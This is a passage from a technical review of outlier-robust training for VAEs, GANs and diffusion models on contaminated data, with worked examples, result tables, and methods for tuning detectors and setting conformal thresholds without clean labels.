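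Outliers that form a tight cluster could reverse the roles of the two parts. Suppose a plain Gaussian mixture is fitted to inliers with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions and outliers that lie along a line, deviating from it by only 0.1. If the narrow part also has a width of 0.1, an inlier's log-likelihood is on average about 47 nats lower under the narrow part than under the wide one. A fixed weight of 5/6 on the narrow part offsets only log 5 = 1.6 nats. The best fit therefore puts the inliers in the wide part and the outliers in the narrow one, and the user would then delete the inliers. MAW's added identity matrix weakens this effect, but it equally weakens the feature meant to distinguish the two parts.

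### Deciding cell by cell

The β-divergence method for tables gives each cell its own weight. *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2019) instead models each cell as coming from either a clean distribution or an outlier distribution. The decoder supplies the clean distribution. The outlier distribution is fixed in advance. It is uniform over the categories for a categorical column and a broad Gaussian for a numerical column, which is first rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

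The estimated probability that cell d is clean has an exact formula:

π_d = sigmoid(E_q[log p(x_d|z) − log p₀(x_d)] + log(α/(1 − α)))

Here p₀ is the outlier distribution and α is the assumed share of clean cells, set to 0.95. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training alternates between computing π_d for each cell in a batch and updating the networks, weighting each cell by its π_d.

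Suppose the decoder predicts a blood pressure of 0 in rescaled units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outlier Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2. A recorded value of 0.5 then has a 98% probability of being clean, compared with 53% for a value of 1.5 and 4% for a value of 2. This crude outlier distribution works here because each comparison involves a single cell, but it would fail for whole images.

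A row's OOD score is the sum of −log π_d over its cells. Unlike raw likelihoods, this score puts numerical and categorical columns on a common scale, and it detected corrupted rows better than summed likelihoods did. The model repairs a suspect cell by replacing its value with the decoder's prediction.

Eduardo and colleagues tested the method on four public tables. They corrupted a fifth of the cells in 1% to 50% of the rows, so between 0.2% and 10% of all cells were wrong. The method detected corrupted cells about as well as a separate prediction network for each column, and better than the other methods. Its repairs were the most accurate on average, although slightly worse than some competitors' on categorical columns. The competitors had an advantage because their settings were tuned on labelled data. Detection changed little as α varied, and high values generally worked best.

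In the supplement, Eduardo and colleagues also tested their model on ten datasets in which whole rows were outliers. Its average AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 80.1% for an earlier Bayesian method, but on two of the datasets it was only about 55%.

The design assumes that a corrupt cell looks wrong given the rest of its row, but repeated errors can break this assumption. Suppose one faulty device produces 5% of the records and gives a value near 3 in several columns. If the decoder starts by predicting 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every row, these cells start with a 57% probability of being clean, which gives them enough weight for the model to begin learning them. The latent code can then record which device produced the row. Once the decoder predicts 3 for that device, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cells' probability of being clean rises to 99.6%.

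### Accelerator pulses without labels

*Resilient VAE* (Humble, Colocho and colleagues, 2023) extends the cell-by-cell method to an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California. Sensors along its particle accelerator record 450 values for each electron pulse, at 120 pulses a second, and nobody has labelled the anomalies. The researchers trained on one day of data at a time. Both an ordinary VAE and the model from Eduardo and colleagues failed to train because the anomalies produced disruptive gradients. Limiting the length of the gradients did not help.

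Resilient VAE adds a weight for the whole sample, γ(x), to the weights for its individual values. Its training objective is

γ(x) [Σ_d π_d(x) E_q[log p(x_d|z)] − β₁KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))]

where β₁ sets the strength of the KL term. When γ is near zero, the sample has almost no effect on training, including through the KL term. In the cell-by-cell model, by contrast, even a row of corrupt cells keeps its full KL term and can still disturb the encoder.

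The outlier distribution is a more diffuse copy of the decoder's prediction. For a Gaussian, it has the same centre and twice the standard deviation. Humble and colleagues considered training a second VAE for the outliers but rejected the idea because it would assume that anomalies have a simple structure, and they expected anomalies to be varied. Robust VQ-VAE instead gives outliers a second codebook, which can learn a recurring kind of outlier but can also take over part of the inlier distribution.

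The method learns where to put the boundary between normal and anomalous, using provisional labels based on rank. Comparing the two Gaussians directly would flag about 17% of normal values, because the diffuse one fits better whenever a value lies more than 1.36 standard deviations from the prediction. With the published settings, the provisional labels mark roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of samples as anomalous, and roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of values within each sensor signal.

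That rule again depends on an assumed contamination rate. On a day without faults, the method would still discard about a tenth of the pulses. If the same fault affected 20% of pulses, about half of the faulty pulses would count as normal even with a perfect ranking, and the model could learn the fault from them.

The flagged pulses formed several clusters, including one in which part of the beam was lost, and the weights showed which sensors were affected. This information is useful to operators, but without labels Humble and colleagues could not measure how many anomalies the method missed or how many of its alarms were false.

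### Deleting suspects and training again

*VSCOUT* (2026) removes suspected outliers from the training data instead of giving them their own part of the model. It is meant for engineers who want to extract a period of normal operation from old records of an industrial process. It trains a VAE on all the data, applies a set of standard detectors to the latent codes, and removes every sample that any detector flags. It also looks for lasting changes over time and removes everything after the first one. It then continues training the VAE on the remaining samples.

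In the final step, the method flags a sample if at least two of four tests flag it: the standard detectors, the position in time relative to the first change, the distance from the centre of the retained codes, and the reconstruction error. If the retraining leaves the set of active latent coordinates unchanged, the method restores the original network weights, which it learned from the contaminated data.

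The simulations used 500 samples with 150 or 250 variables and shifted every variable in the outliers. For outliers scattered through the record, the model's average F1 score at 1% to 5% contamination was 53%, against 57% for a plain VAE. At 10% to 20% contamination it was 71%, against 35% for the plain VAE and 76% for isolation forest.

Part of the lead over the plain VAE probably comes from the choice of threshold. On log-normal data at the higher contamination rates, the VAE flagged only about 0.1% of normal samples and caught about 55% of the outliers. The VAE may have ranked the samples well but flagged too few. An AUROC for these simulations would help settle this.

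The rule about changes over time assumes that the process starts out normal and that any lasting change is a fault. When the normal data had two clusters and the fault was sustained, the method wrongly flagged about a third of normal samples at 10% to 20% contamination. The method would do even worse on a machine that ran badly for its first week and was then repaired, because it would keep the faulty week as its baseline and discard the healthy data that followed.

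## Robust training of GANs and diffusion models

Most of the methods so far need a loss for each training sample so they can give badly fitted samples less weight. A GAN has no such loss because its generator never reconstructs a training image and its discriminator only compares real images with generated ones. Robust GANs therefore change the measure of distance between the distributions of real and generated images. Diffusion models do compute a loss for each sample, and their robust versions are closer to the VAE methods.

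### Why the Wasserstein distance reaches every outlier

A Wasserstein GAN trains its generator to reduce the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, the same distance that MAW applies to latent codes:

W(P_train, p_θ) = min over π of ∫∫ c(x, y) π(x, y) dx dy

Here c(x, y) is the distance between a real image x and a generated image y, and the transport plan π(x, y) specifies how much probability mass moves between them. Summing π over all y must give P_train(x), and summing it over all x must give p_θ(y). The first of these marginal constraints requires every training image to receive its full share of the generated mass, even if it is an outlier.

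In the earlier mixture, 90% of the data is near 0 and 10% is near 10. If we ignore the spread within each group, a generator that produces only inliers has a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the training data, because a tenth of its mass must move a distance of 10. A generator that produces 10% outliers has a distance of 0. If the outliers were at 1,000 instead, the first generator's distance would be 100. Training to minimize this distance therefore favours generating the outliers, and does so more strongly the farther they are from the inliers.

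A Wasserstein GAN never computes the plan. It uses an equivalent formula, the dual:

W(P_train, p_θ) = max over D of E_train[D(x)] − E_θ[D(y)]

The discriminator D outputs a number for each image. It must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs for two images can differ by at most the distance between them. In the example, D(x) = x averages 1 on the training data and 0 on samples from the inlier-only generator, and the difference between these averages equals the distance of 1.

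### Leaving some mass unmatched

Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, relax the marginal constraints. Their general formula allows changes to both distributions, but for GANs they change only the training data:

W_ρ(P_train, p_θ) = min over P̃ of W(P̃, p_θ), subject to D_χ²(P̃ ‖ P_train) ≤ ρ

P̃ is a reweighted version of the training distribution, and ρ limits how far the reweighting can go, as measured by the χ² divergence. Writing P̃(x) = w(x)P_train(x) gives the dual that the GAN uses:

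min over w, max over D of E_train[w(x)D(x)] − E_θ[D(y)]

A third network computes the weights on the training images, which must be non-negative, average 1, and satisfy E_train[(w − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ. The discriminator learns to give high values to real images that the generator rarely produces, and the weight network lowers the weights of those images to reduce the difference. The weights therefore depend on how far an image is from what the generator produces rather than on its likelihood. This might help with simple outliers such as house numbers, which likelihood weights favour.

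If the contamination rate ε is known, it can be used to choose ρ. The ideal weights are 0 for outliers and 1/(1 − ε) for inliers. Their mean squared deviation from 1 is ε/(1 − ε), and ρ should be half of this, ε/(2(1 − ε)), or about 0.056 at 10% contamination. With that value, the inlier-only generator in the example has a robust distance of 0. Balaji and colleagues prove that the robust distance is then no larger than the ordinary distance between the generator and the clean data, but this doesn't prove that the method discards the right samples.

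When ε is unknown, they suggest computing the robust distance for several values of ρ and looking for the bend where it stops falling steeply. They illustrate this on a mixture of Gaussians with 5% outliers. If ρ is too large, the method can discard inliers, because it can assign zero weight to a fraction 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ) of the training set. This fraction is 17% at ρ = 0.1 and 37.5% at ρ = 0.3.

### Results for robust GANs

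In 2020, Balaji and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with MNIST digits. The ordinary Wasserstein GAN generated both, while the samples they show from the robust one contain only photographs. When they tested different values of ρ, the FID fell from 37.5 at ρ = 0 to 29.9 at ρ = 0.1, and was 30.2 at ρ = 0.15. They also trained a robust GAN on a collection of sketches that already contained other kinds of image. It produced only images that looked like sketches, and its weight network gave low weights to the other images.

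Allowing the GAN to ignore some of its training data did little harm when the data was clean. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 21.6 with ρ = 0.3, which allows the GAN to ignore over a third of the images, and 21.7 with ordinary training.

They also checked whether the method discards rare inliers, using a set of celebrity faces that included few men. When men made up 2% of the training set, a classifier labelled 4.8% of the robust GAN's faces as male and 5.2% of the ordinary GAN's. Both figures are more than twice the true share, possibly because the classifier mislabelled some women. If so, the measured share could stay well above zero even if the GAN had stopped generating men. When men made up 5% to 20% of the training set, the generated share rose with the true one, which is more reassuring. However, male and female faces look much alike, so this is an easy test for a method that discards distant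 samples.

The result most relevant to detection is a pair of histograms showing that the network gave much lower weights to digits than to photographs. Balaji and colleagues report no AUROC, and the histograms do not show whether the network would also give low weights to outliers that were not in its training data.

*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) applies a similar idea directly to detection. It matches a contaminated collection with a clean one and flags the samples whose transport cost is too high. The method requires a clean reference set, which many users of contaminated data do not have.

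### Transport penalties and diffusion

Later methods mostly use penalties instead of a fixed limit. Unbalanced optimal transport minimises

τ ∫∫ c(x, y) π(x, y) dx dy + D₁(π₁ ‖ source) + D₂(π₂ ‖ target)

where π₁ and π₂ are the plan's own marginals, D₁ and D₂ penalise their differences from the two distributions, and τ sets the importance of transport cost. Suppose one source point and one target point have equal mass, nothing else is nearby, and both penalties are KL divergences. The best plan then moves a fraction exp(−τc/2) of the mass. This is 95% when τc = 0.1 and 0.7% when τc = 10, so the plan leaves distant outliers almost entirely unmatched.

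Balaji and colleagues could not train a GAN with this version because its dual needs two linked discriminators. UOTM, a 2023 method, avoided the problem by using the transport map itself as the generator. In *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset* (2023), Dao, Ta and colleagues extended UOTM to DDGAN, a hybrid that removes noise in a few large steps and trains each step as a GAN. They call the result RDUOT. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 contaminated with MNIST digits.

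| Digits in the training set | DDGAN, digits generated | DDGAN, FID | RDUOT, digits generated | RDUOT, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3.75 | – | 2.95 |
| 3% | 3.2% | 4.76 | 0.2% | 3.43 |
| 5% | 4.1% | 8.81 | 1.7% | 4.37 |
| 7% | 6.9% | 9.55 | 2.3% | 5.17 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 14.77 | 3.8% | 6.98 |

DDGAN generated digits at close to the rate in its training set, as a perfect model of the mixture would. RDUOT generated far fewer, but it became less effective as contamination rose, removing 93% of the digits at 3% contamination and 62% at 10%. Some of RDUOT's lead in FID comes from better training in general, since it also has a better FID when trained on clean data. Between 0% and 10% contamination, RDUOT's FID rose by 4 points and DDGAN's by 11.

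On larger images of celebrity faces with 5% contamination, RDUOT had a better FID with every kind of outlier tested. The gap was smallest for upside-down faces (5.99 against 6.48), which are a harder case than digits because they have the same colours and textures as the inliers.

Dao and colleagues also retested the robust GAN from 2020. Its FID was 10.6 at 3% contamination and 10.7 at 5%, worse than unprotected DDGAN's, and they concluded that it was hard to train. A version of this GAN with DDGAN's architecture scored 11.4 even on clean data, so contamination apparently did not limit its performance.

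Combining transport with diffusion raises a further difficulty because noise makes outliers harder to exclude. A noised image is √ᾱ times the original plus random noise, where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as noise increases, so the distance between an inlier and an outlier shrinks by the factor √ᾱ. At ᾱ = 0.01, the distance is a tenth of the original and a squared-distance cost is a hundredth. In the two-point example, τc would fall from 10 to 0.1 and the matched fraction would rise from 0.7% to 95%, so the method would hardly exclude the outlier.

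RDUOT therefore measures transport cost to the predicted clean image instead of the next, slightly less noisy one. At 5% contamination, a version that transported to the noisy images had an FID of 6.94, compared with 4.37 for the final method. On clean data their scores were almost equal, at 3.09 and 2.95, so the choice matters mainly when outliers are present.

*Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (Yoon, Choi and Choi, 2026) adapts the approach to models that generate a requested class. Outliers can do more damage in these models because each class has fewer samples. In a set of 50,000 images with ten labels, 500 outliers that all had the same label would make up about 9% of that class.

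One robustness test used two-dimensional points forming two circles, with 1% outliers. Strict matching gave 4.4 times the error of relaxed matching when the outliers were 4 to 5 units from the centre, and 1.5 times the error when they were 1.5 to 2 units away. Relaxed matching therefore helps most when outliers are far from the normal data, but a scan with one small lesion is close to a normal scan in pixel space.

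Yoon and colleagues' only image experiments used clean CIFAR-10. Relaxing the constraints lowered the FID from 33.0 to 5.3 even without contamination, so a better FID after contaminated training would not prove that such a model rejects outliers. In related work on averaging several distributions, Gazdieva (2024) reports removing outliers from the input distributions in *Robust Barycenter Estimation using Semi-Unbalanced Neural Optimal Transport*.

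### Huber losses for diffusion models

Ordinary diffusion training minimises the squared error of the predicted noise:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

In this formula, ε is the noise added to the training image (not the contamination rate), x_t is the noised image at step t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. As with a VAE's squared pixel error, each error's influence on training grows in proportion to its size.

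Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, apply a different function to each coordinate r of the error:

H_δ(r) = δ²(√(1 + r²/δ²) − 1)

The pseudo-Huber loss is close to ½r² for small errors and grows linearly for large ones. Its gradient is r/√(1 + r²/δ²), which never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.1, the gradient for an error of 1 is about twice the gradient for an error of 0.05, whereas with squared error it is 20 times as large. The gradient doesn't fall towards zero for very large errors, so outliers still have a limited influence.

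The schedule sets δ = δ₀^(t/T), where t is the current noise step and T is the number of steps. With δ₀ = 0.1, δ falls from 1 for images with almost no noise to 0.32 halfway and 0.1 for pure noise. The loss is therefore most robust at high noise levels, where generation begins and where Khrapov and colleagues consider the model most vulnerable. It stays close to squared error at low noise levels, where the model adds fine detail. Reversing the schedule gave the worst results.

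One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on seven sets of 6 to 17 pictures, with one subject or style per set, and replaced up to 45% of each set with unrelated pictures. The score is the similarity of generated images to the clean pictures after contaminated training, minus the same similarity after clean training, so a value near zero means contamination did little damage.

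At 45% contamination, the scheduled loss did better than squared error on five of the seven datasets. The average score over all seven was −0.20 for squared error, −0.21 for a pseudo-Huber loss with constant δ, and −0.10 for the scheduled version, so the benefit came from the schedule. On the other two datasets, contamination had barely hurt squared error (scores of −0.01 and 0.00), and the scheduled loss did worse, at −0.13 and −0.22. Using it could therefore reduce quality when the contamination is fairly harmless.

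Khrapov and colleagues also adapted a speech model to 14 new voices, using 16 recordings of each target speaker and 4 of another speaker. The scheduled loss produced fewer samples that sounded unlike the target speaker. They did not test either model as a detector.

*RDDPM* (August 2025) justifies robust losses by treating diffusion training as regression. The noised image and the step number are the inputs, the noise is the value to predict, and squared error is the maximum-likelihood choice if the prediction errors are Gaussian. One can then substitute any loss from robust regression. The paper derives two versions:

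- **Huber:** the loss is ½r² when |r| ≤ δ and δ(|r| − ½δ) otherwise.
- **Least trimmed squares:** this is trimming applied to noise prediction, keeping a fraction λ of each batch.

The reported experiments use the Huber version with δ = 0.2. The trimmed version would have suited the largest experiment poorly because its batches had only four images. At 20% contamination, 41% of such batches contain no outlier, so dropping one image in four would often discard an inlier.

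The loss compares noise values, which have no fixed limits. The paper's description of δ = 0.2 as a tenth of the possible error range would hold for pixel values, which run from −1 to 1. For a network that predicts zero noise, 84% of the errors exceed 0.2 in magnitude, so the loss starts out linear for most pixels, whether or not the image is an outlier.

### Weights from a divergence

In *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (June 2026), Li and Dong derive sample weights from the Gaussian steps of a diffusion model. Given a training image and its noised version x_t, the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1} follows a Gaussian with a known mean μ̃ and variance σ². The model predicts a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and the same variance. The per-step mismatch is

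m = ‖μ̃ − μ_θ‖² / (2σ²) = w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where w_t depends only on the noise schedule. This m is exactly the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, so training with the KL divergence gives the usual squared loss and an influence weight of 1 for every sample.

The squared Hellinger distance gives a different weight. Let r be the ratio of the true density to the model's density at a point drawn from the model. Because the two Gaussians have the same variance, log r is itself Gaussian, with mean −m and variance 2m. The average of r is 1, so the distance, scaled to agree with m for small errors, is

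h(m) = 2E[(√r − 1)²] = 4(1 − E[√r])

For a Gaussian log r, the average of √r is exp(−m/2 + m/4) = exp(−m/4). Hence

h(m) = 4(1 − exp(−m/4)), with derivative h′(m) = exp(−m/4)

The derivative multiplies each sample's ordinary gradient, so it is the influence weight. For a fixed noise level, the last two columns below give the relative length of the gradient at the network's output, which is √m times the weight.

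| Mismatch m | Hellinger loss | Influence weight | Pull, squared loss | Pull, Hellinger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.975 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 0.368 | 2.00 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 3.97 | 0.0067 | 4.47 | 0.03 |

The sample at m = 20 has 14 times as much influence as the one at m = 0.1 under squared loss, but about a tenth as much under the Hellinger loss. The Hellinger loss makes a sample's influence peak at m = 2 and then fall towards zero, whereas Huber losses only cap it.

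Li and Dong also test the negative exponential divergence (NED). Its weight has no simple formula, so they compute it numerically, which adds less than 1% to training time. For large m, the weight approaches e/(4√m) × exp(−m/4), which at m = 20 is about a seventh of the Hellinger weight.

The Hellinger weight has the same exponential form as the β-divergence weight for VAEs. It also matches the weight derived from an older robust loss, the Welsch–Leclerc kernel c(1 − exp(−r/c)), with c = 4 and r as the sample's loss. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts c during training by interpreting the weights as probabilities that samples are inliers. The Hellinger formula fixes c at 4, so there is nothing to tune, but the loss cannot adapt to the data.

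That could be a problem because m adds up errors over all pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a network that predicts zero noise has a squared error of about 3,072. With the paper's noise schedule and a step variance of β_t (the noise variance at step t), m is about 17 halfway through the steps, giving a weight of 0.015. At the lowest noise level, m is about 1,536 and the weight rounds to zero. If the code averages over pixels instead, m never exceeds about 0.5 for that network and every weight is at least 0.88, so the loss would behave almost like squared error. As with the robust VAE, printing the weights would reveal such problems, but this should be done at several noise levels because the formula can separate noise levels more strongly than it separates inliers from outliers.

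### The CIFAR-10 test

Li and Dong trained a small diffusion model three times at each contamination rate, using a different random seed each time. The table gives the mean FID against clean test images and the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Contamination | Squared loss | Hellinger | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
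| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

At 30% contamination, NED's mean is 15.5 points better than the squared loss's, but results vary so much between runs that this difference has a standard error of about 20 points, assuming the runs are independent. NED has the better mean at every contamination rate, which is mildly encouraging, and more runs could show whether the improvement is real.

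A separate comparison with other robust losses used a single seed. At 30% contamination, the FID was 55.1 for NED, 56.2 for Hellinger, 94.0 for a Huber loss and 90.5 for capped squared error. These gaps look much larger, but Hellinger averaged 91.9 over three seeds, and if the single run was one of those three, the other two averaged about 110. The researchers also left the Huber and capped losses at their default settings. In a single run on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, NED scored 75.3, while Hellinger (99.4) did no better than squared loss (98.0).

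Li and Dong contaminated the training data with degraded CIFAR-10 photographs rather than images from another class or dataset. They blurred the photographs, changed their contrast, or added noise to patches or scattered pixels. A blurred photograph has less detail to recover, so the network may denoise it more accurately than a sharp one and give it a higher weight. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contamination with masked faces or house numbers. It also did not measure OOD detection.

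### RDDPM as a detector

*RDDPM* tests detection on the MVTec product photographs. It adds noise to each test image for a quarter of the usual steps, denoises the image, and compares the result with the original pixel by pixel.

In the larger experiment, the training set had 4,096 normal images and 957 with real defects, a contamination rate of 19%. One test set had 209 images with the same types of defect as the training set, and another had 92 images with five types that were not in the training set.

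| Test defects | Ordinary diffusion model | RDDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Types also in the training set | 76% | 78% |
| Types absent from the training set | 69% | 71% |

These are pixel-level AUROCs. If the robust loss worked mainly by stopping the model from learning the defects in its training set, the gain should be larger for those defect types than for others. The gain was two points for both, which could equally reflect better training in general. There is no clean baseline and no measure of variation between runs, so even the two-point gain is uncertain.

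The other experiment used only two products, carpet and metal grid. The researchers cut normal images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and corrupted 20% of the patches by making most of their small blocks five times as bright. They then tested the model on real defects, which were not in the training data.

| Method | Carpet, AUROC | Carpet, error on normal areas | Grid, AUROC | Grid, error on normal areas |
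|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDDPM | 56.7% | 0.125 | 63.7% | 0.090 |
| AnoDDPM | 46.5% | 0.212 | 47.3% | 0.219 |
| DiffusionAD | 49.1% | 0.120 | 55.7% | 0.086 |

RDDPM beats the better of two existing diffusion-based detectors, AnoDDPM and DiffusionAD, by about 8 points on both products, but its AUROC of 57% on carpet is still close to guessing. The comparison doesn't include the ordinary diffusion model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Huber loss. RDDPM also led with no contamination, which again suggests that it is a better detector overall and not just a more robust one.

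### Do samples and detection improve together?

No study here measures both the quality of newly generated images and the detection of new outliers for the same models.

| Study | Quality measure | Detection measure |
|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | FID | Weights of training images, no AUROC |
| Dao and colleagues | FID, share of outliers generated | None |
| Yoon and colleagues | Distance from clean points | None |
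| Khrapov and colleagues | Similarity to clean images and voices | None |
| Li and Dong | FID | None |
| RDDPM | Reconstruction error on normal areas | Pixel-level AUROC |

Balaji and colleagues come closest to showing a joint improvement, because the same robust GAN generated better samples and gave training outliers lower weights. RDDPM's results are mixed. It beat AnoDDPM on both reconstruction and detection, but compared with DiffusionAD, it detected defects better and reconstructed normal areas slightly worse.

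Changing RDDPM's δ had a similar effect. Of the five settings tested, δ = 0, which makes the loss depend on absolute errors, gave the lowest reconstruction error (0.067) but the worst detection. Detection was best at δ = 0.2, where the error was 0.090. The researchers suspect that the model with δ = 0 learned an average of the training images, which would keep its error misleadingly low.

A model can also reconstruct features that it wouldn't generate, because generation and detection start from different inputs. A diffusion model generates an image from pure noise, but the detector starts from a partly noised test image, which keeps roughly 70% of its contrast after a quarter of the noise steps. If a scratch is still visible in that image, the model might preserve it even if it would never generate one. Generation and detection should be more closely linked for a GAN that searches for the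 closest image it can generate. If the generator can no longer produce digits, it should reconstruct a digit badly. But any rare inliers that it has stopped generating would also get high OOD scores.

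## Tuning the detector and setting a threshold without clean labels

Every robust criterion has a parameter that controls its strength, such as β in a robust divergence or the trimming rate. Without labelled outliers, a user can't try several values and keep the one with the highest AUROC, so they have to choose using indirect evidence.

Label-free selection has a poor record. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven families of label-free selection methods on 39 datasets, each choosing among 297 configurations of eight older detectors. Methods that judged each detector separately, for instance by how cleanly its scores split into two groups, did no better than random choice. Methods that favoured agreement between detectors beat random choice, but not an isolation forest with random settings. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking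 in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still describes the benefit of existing methods as limited. Choosing one setting of one model is easier than choosing among eight kinds of detector, but these results suggest using label-free checks to rule out bad values rather than to find the best one.

### Choosing the strength of the criterion

The most direct check uses synthetic outliers. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a small set of normal images, sets some aside as normal examples, and turns the others into anomalies, either by pasting a piece of an image elsewhere in the same image or by blending two images with a pretrained diffusion model. It then selects the candidate detector that best separates the two groups.

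When one bird species was normal and all others were anomalies, ranking ten detectors on the blended images put the best one first in 109 of 200 cases, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. On MVTec's industrial defects, this ranking found the best detector in only 2 of 15 cases, and the selected detectors averaged an AUROC of 70.6%, below the 73.3% from always choosing the largest model. Unrelated photographs were little help in ranking detectors because nearly every detector separated them perfectly from normal images. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly reports near-perfect validation results on known and synthetic anomalies but sometimes poor results on unknown ones.

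Tuning a robust criterion also requires adding some of the synthetic outliers to the training set, as in the injection test, and keeping others for scoring. Otherwise, the scores don't show whether the model ignores outliers it was trained on, and β = 0 may look as good as any other value. The injected outliers raise the contamination rate, so the selected setting may be somewhat too strong for the original data.

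The normal validation images need checking by hand, because outliers among them can make a model damaged by contamination score better than a robust one. Suppose 10% of these images are really outliers. A robust model that scores those outliers as high as the synthetic ones, and the rest lower, gets an AUROC of 95%. An ordinary model that has learned the real outliers, and so scores them like inliers, can get 100% and would be selected. Fung and colleagues needed as few as ten normal images, so checking them takes little work.

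Another approach uses only the training scores. *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pre-trained Time-series Model* (2026) selects the configuration with the largest expected anomaly gap, a measure computed from the top tenth of the training scores. The researchers had some labelled faults but did not use them for this step, to avoid tuning the detector to known failures. However, a rare group of inliers can produce a gap as easily as outliers can, so this measure may favour a configuration that rejects those inliers.

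**Stability across random seeds** is worth checking at every setting. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) describes one VAE design whose performance was highly unstable over 30 seeds, so a single run at each value of β could mostly measure luck. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), which applies a normalizing flow to particle collisions, compares runs in three ways:

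- the overlap between the 0.1% of events with the highest scores in each run
- the rank correlation between the scores of all events
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores

For a detector, the overlap matters most. Two runs can have identical score distributions and still flag entirely different samples.

Stable results can also be wrong. In *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026), another study of particle collisions, removing the component that kept the score independent of mass made the results more consistent across six seeds, because the model had learned a shortcut, a score that tracked mass. Too high a β can have a similar effect. If the VAE outputs the same image for every input, as the shoe model did at β = 0.0009, reconstruction error measures only the distance from that image, and every run may rank the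 inputs similarly.

**Looking at generated samples** shows when a criterion is too weak, because recognisable outliers appear among them. But choosing settings this way tends to make them too strong, since samples look tidiest when the unusual inliers are gone as well as the outliers.

Combining the checks does not remove their biases. *RAMSeS* (2026) points out that a composite of prediction error, agreement with other detectors and performance on synthetic anomalies relies on the synthetic anomalies resembling real ones, and may overrate detectors that agree with the majority. A cautious rule is to use the weakest setting that rejects several kinds of injected outlier in most runs, then check its effect on rare inliers.

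### Checking for lost inliers

A robust criterion can make the model treat rare inliers, such as healthy brains with unusual anatomy, as outliers, and the overall false-alarm rate may not reveal this. If a healthy subgroup makes up 3% of inliers, and the detector flags 60% of that subgroup but only 3.3% of the other inliers, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%.

If a subgroup is known, we can check whether the detector flags it too often by counting how many of 100 new, healthy members score above the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about five should, and twelve or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. Repeating the test on a model with ordinary training shows whether the robust criterion is responsible for the excess. If both models flag the subgroup equally often, it was probably too small or too varied to learn.

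The subgroup's share of generated samples gives separate evidence, but classifier errors have to be taken into account. Suppose the subgroup makes up 2% of inliers, and a classifier recognises 95% of its members but also assigns 3% of other images to it. Among 2,000 generated images, it would count about 97 members if the model had kept the subgroup and 60 if the model had lost it completely. The corrected share is

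(observed share − 3%) / (95% − 3%)

Unknown subgroups are harder to protect. The best available check is to have an expert review the training samples with the lowest weights. If many are legitimate, the criterion is too strong, or these samples need a fixed weight of 1 so the model keeps learning from them. Ranking a subgroup's members only against one another would equalise the false-alarm rate, but it would also raise that subgroup's threshold and make real lesions in such brains harder to detect.

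### From a score to a threshold

Conformal outlier detection sets a threshold by ranking each new input among a reference set of inliers. If the reference set has n samples with scores s₁ to sₙ, and the new input scores s, its p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. A new inlier is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the actual false-alarm rate is at most α. This guarantee holds for any detector, although a bad one will catch few outliers.

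The reference samples must not come from the training set, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the method. A model usually fits its training samples better than new ones, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

The guarantee also assumes a clean reference set, which is unlikely if the samples come from the same source as contaminated training data. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, showed that contamination usually makes the threshold too strict rather than too lenient. They proved that

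false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F)

where the reference set has n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers, and F is the average share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a detector has 1,000 reference samples, 20 of them outliers, and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags a new input that scores above the threshold, which is the 50th-highest reference score. If the outliers have the 20 highest scores, only 30 of the 980 inliers score at or above the threshold. A new inlier then has a 30 in 981 chance of being flagged, or 3.1% instead of 5%. The formula gives the same answer with F = 0.

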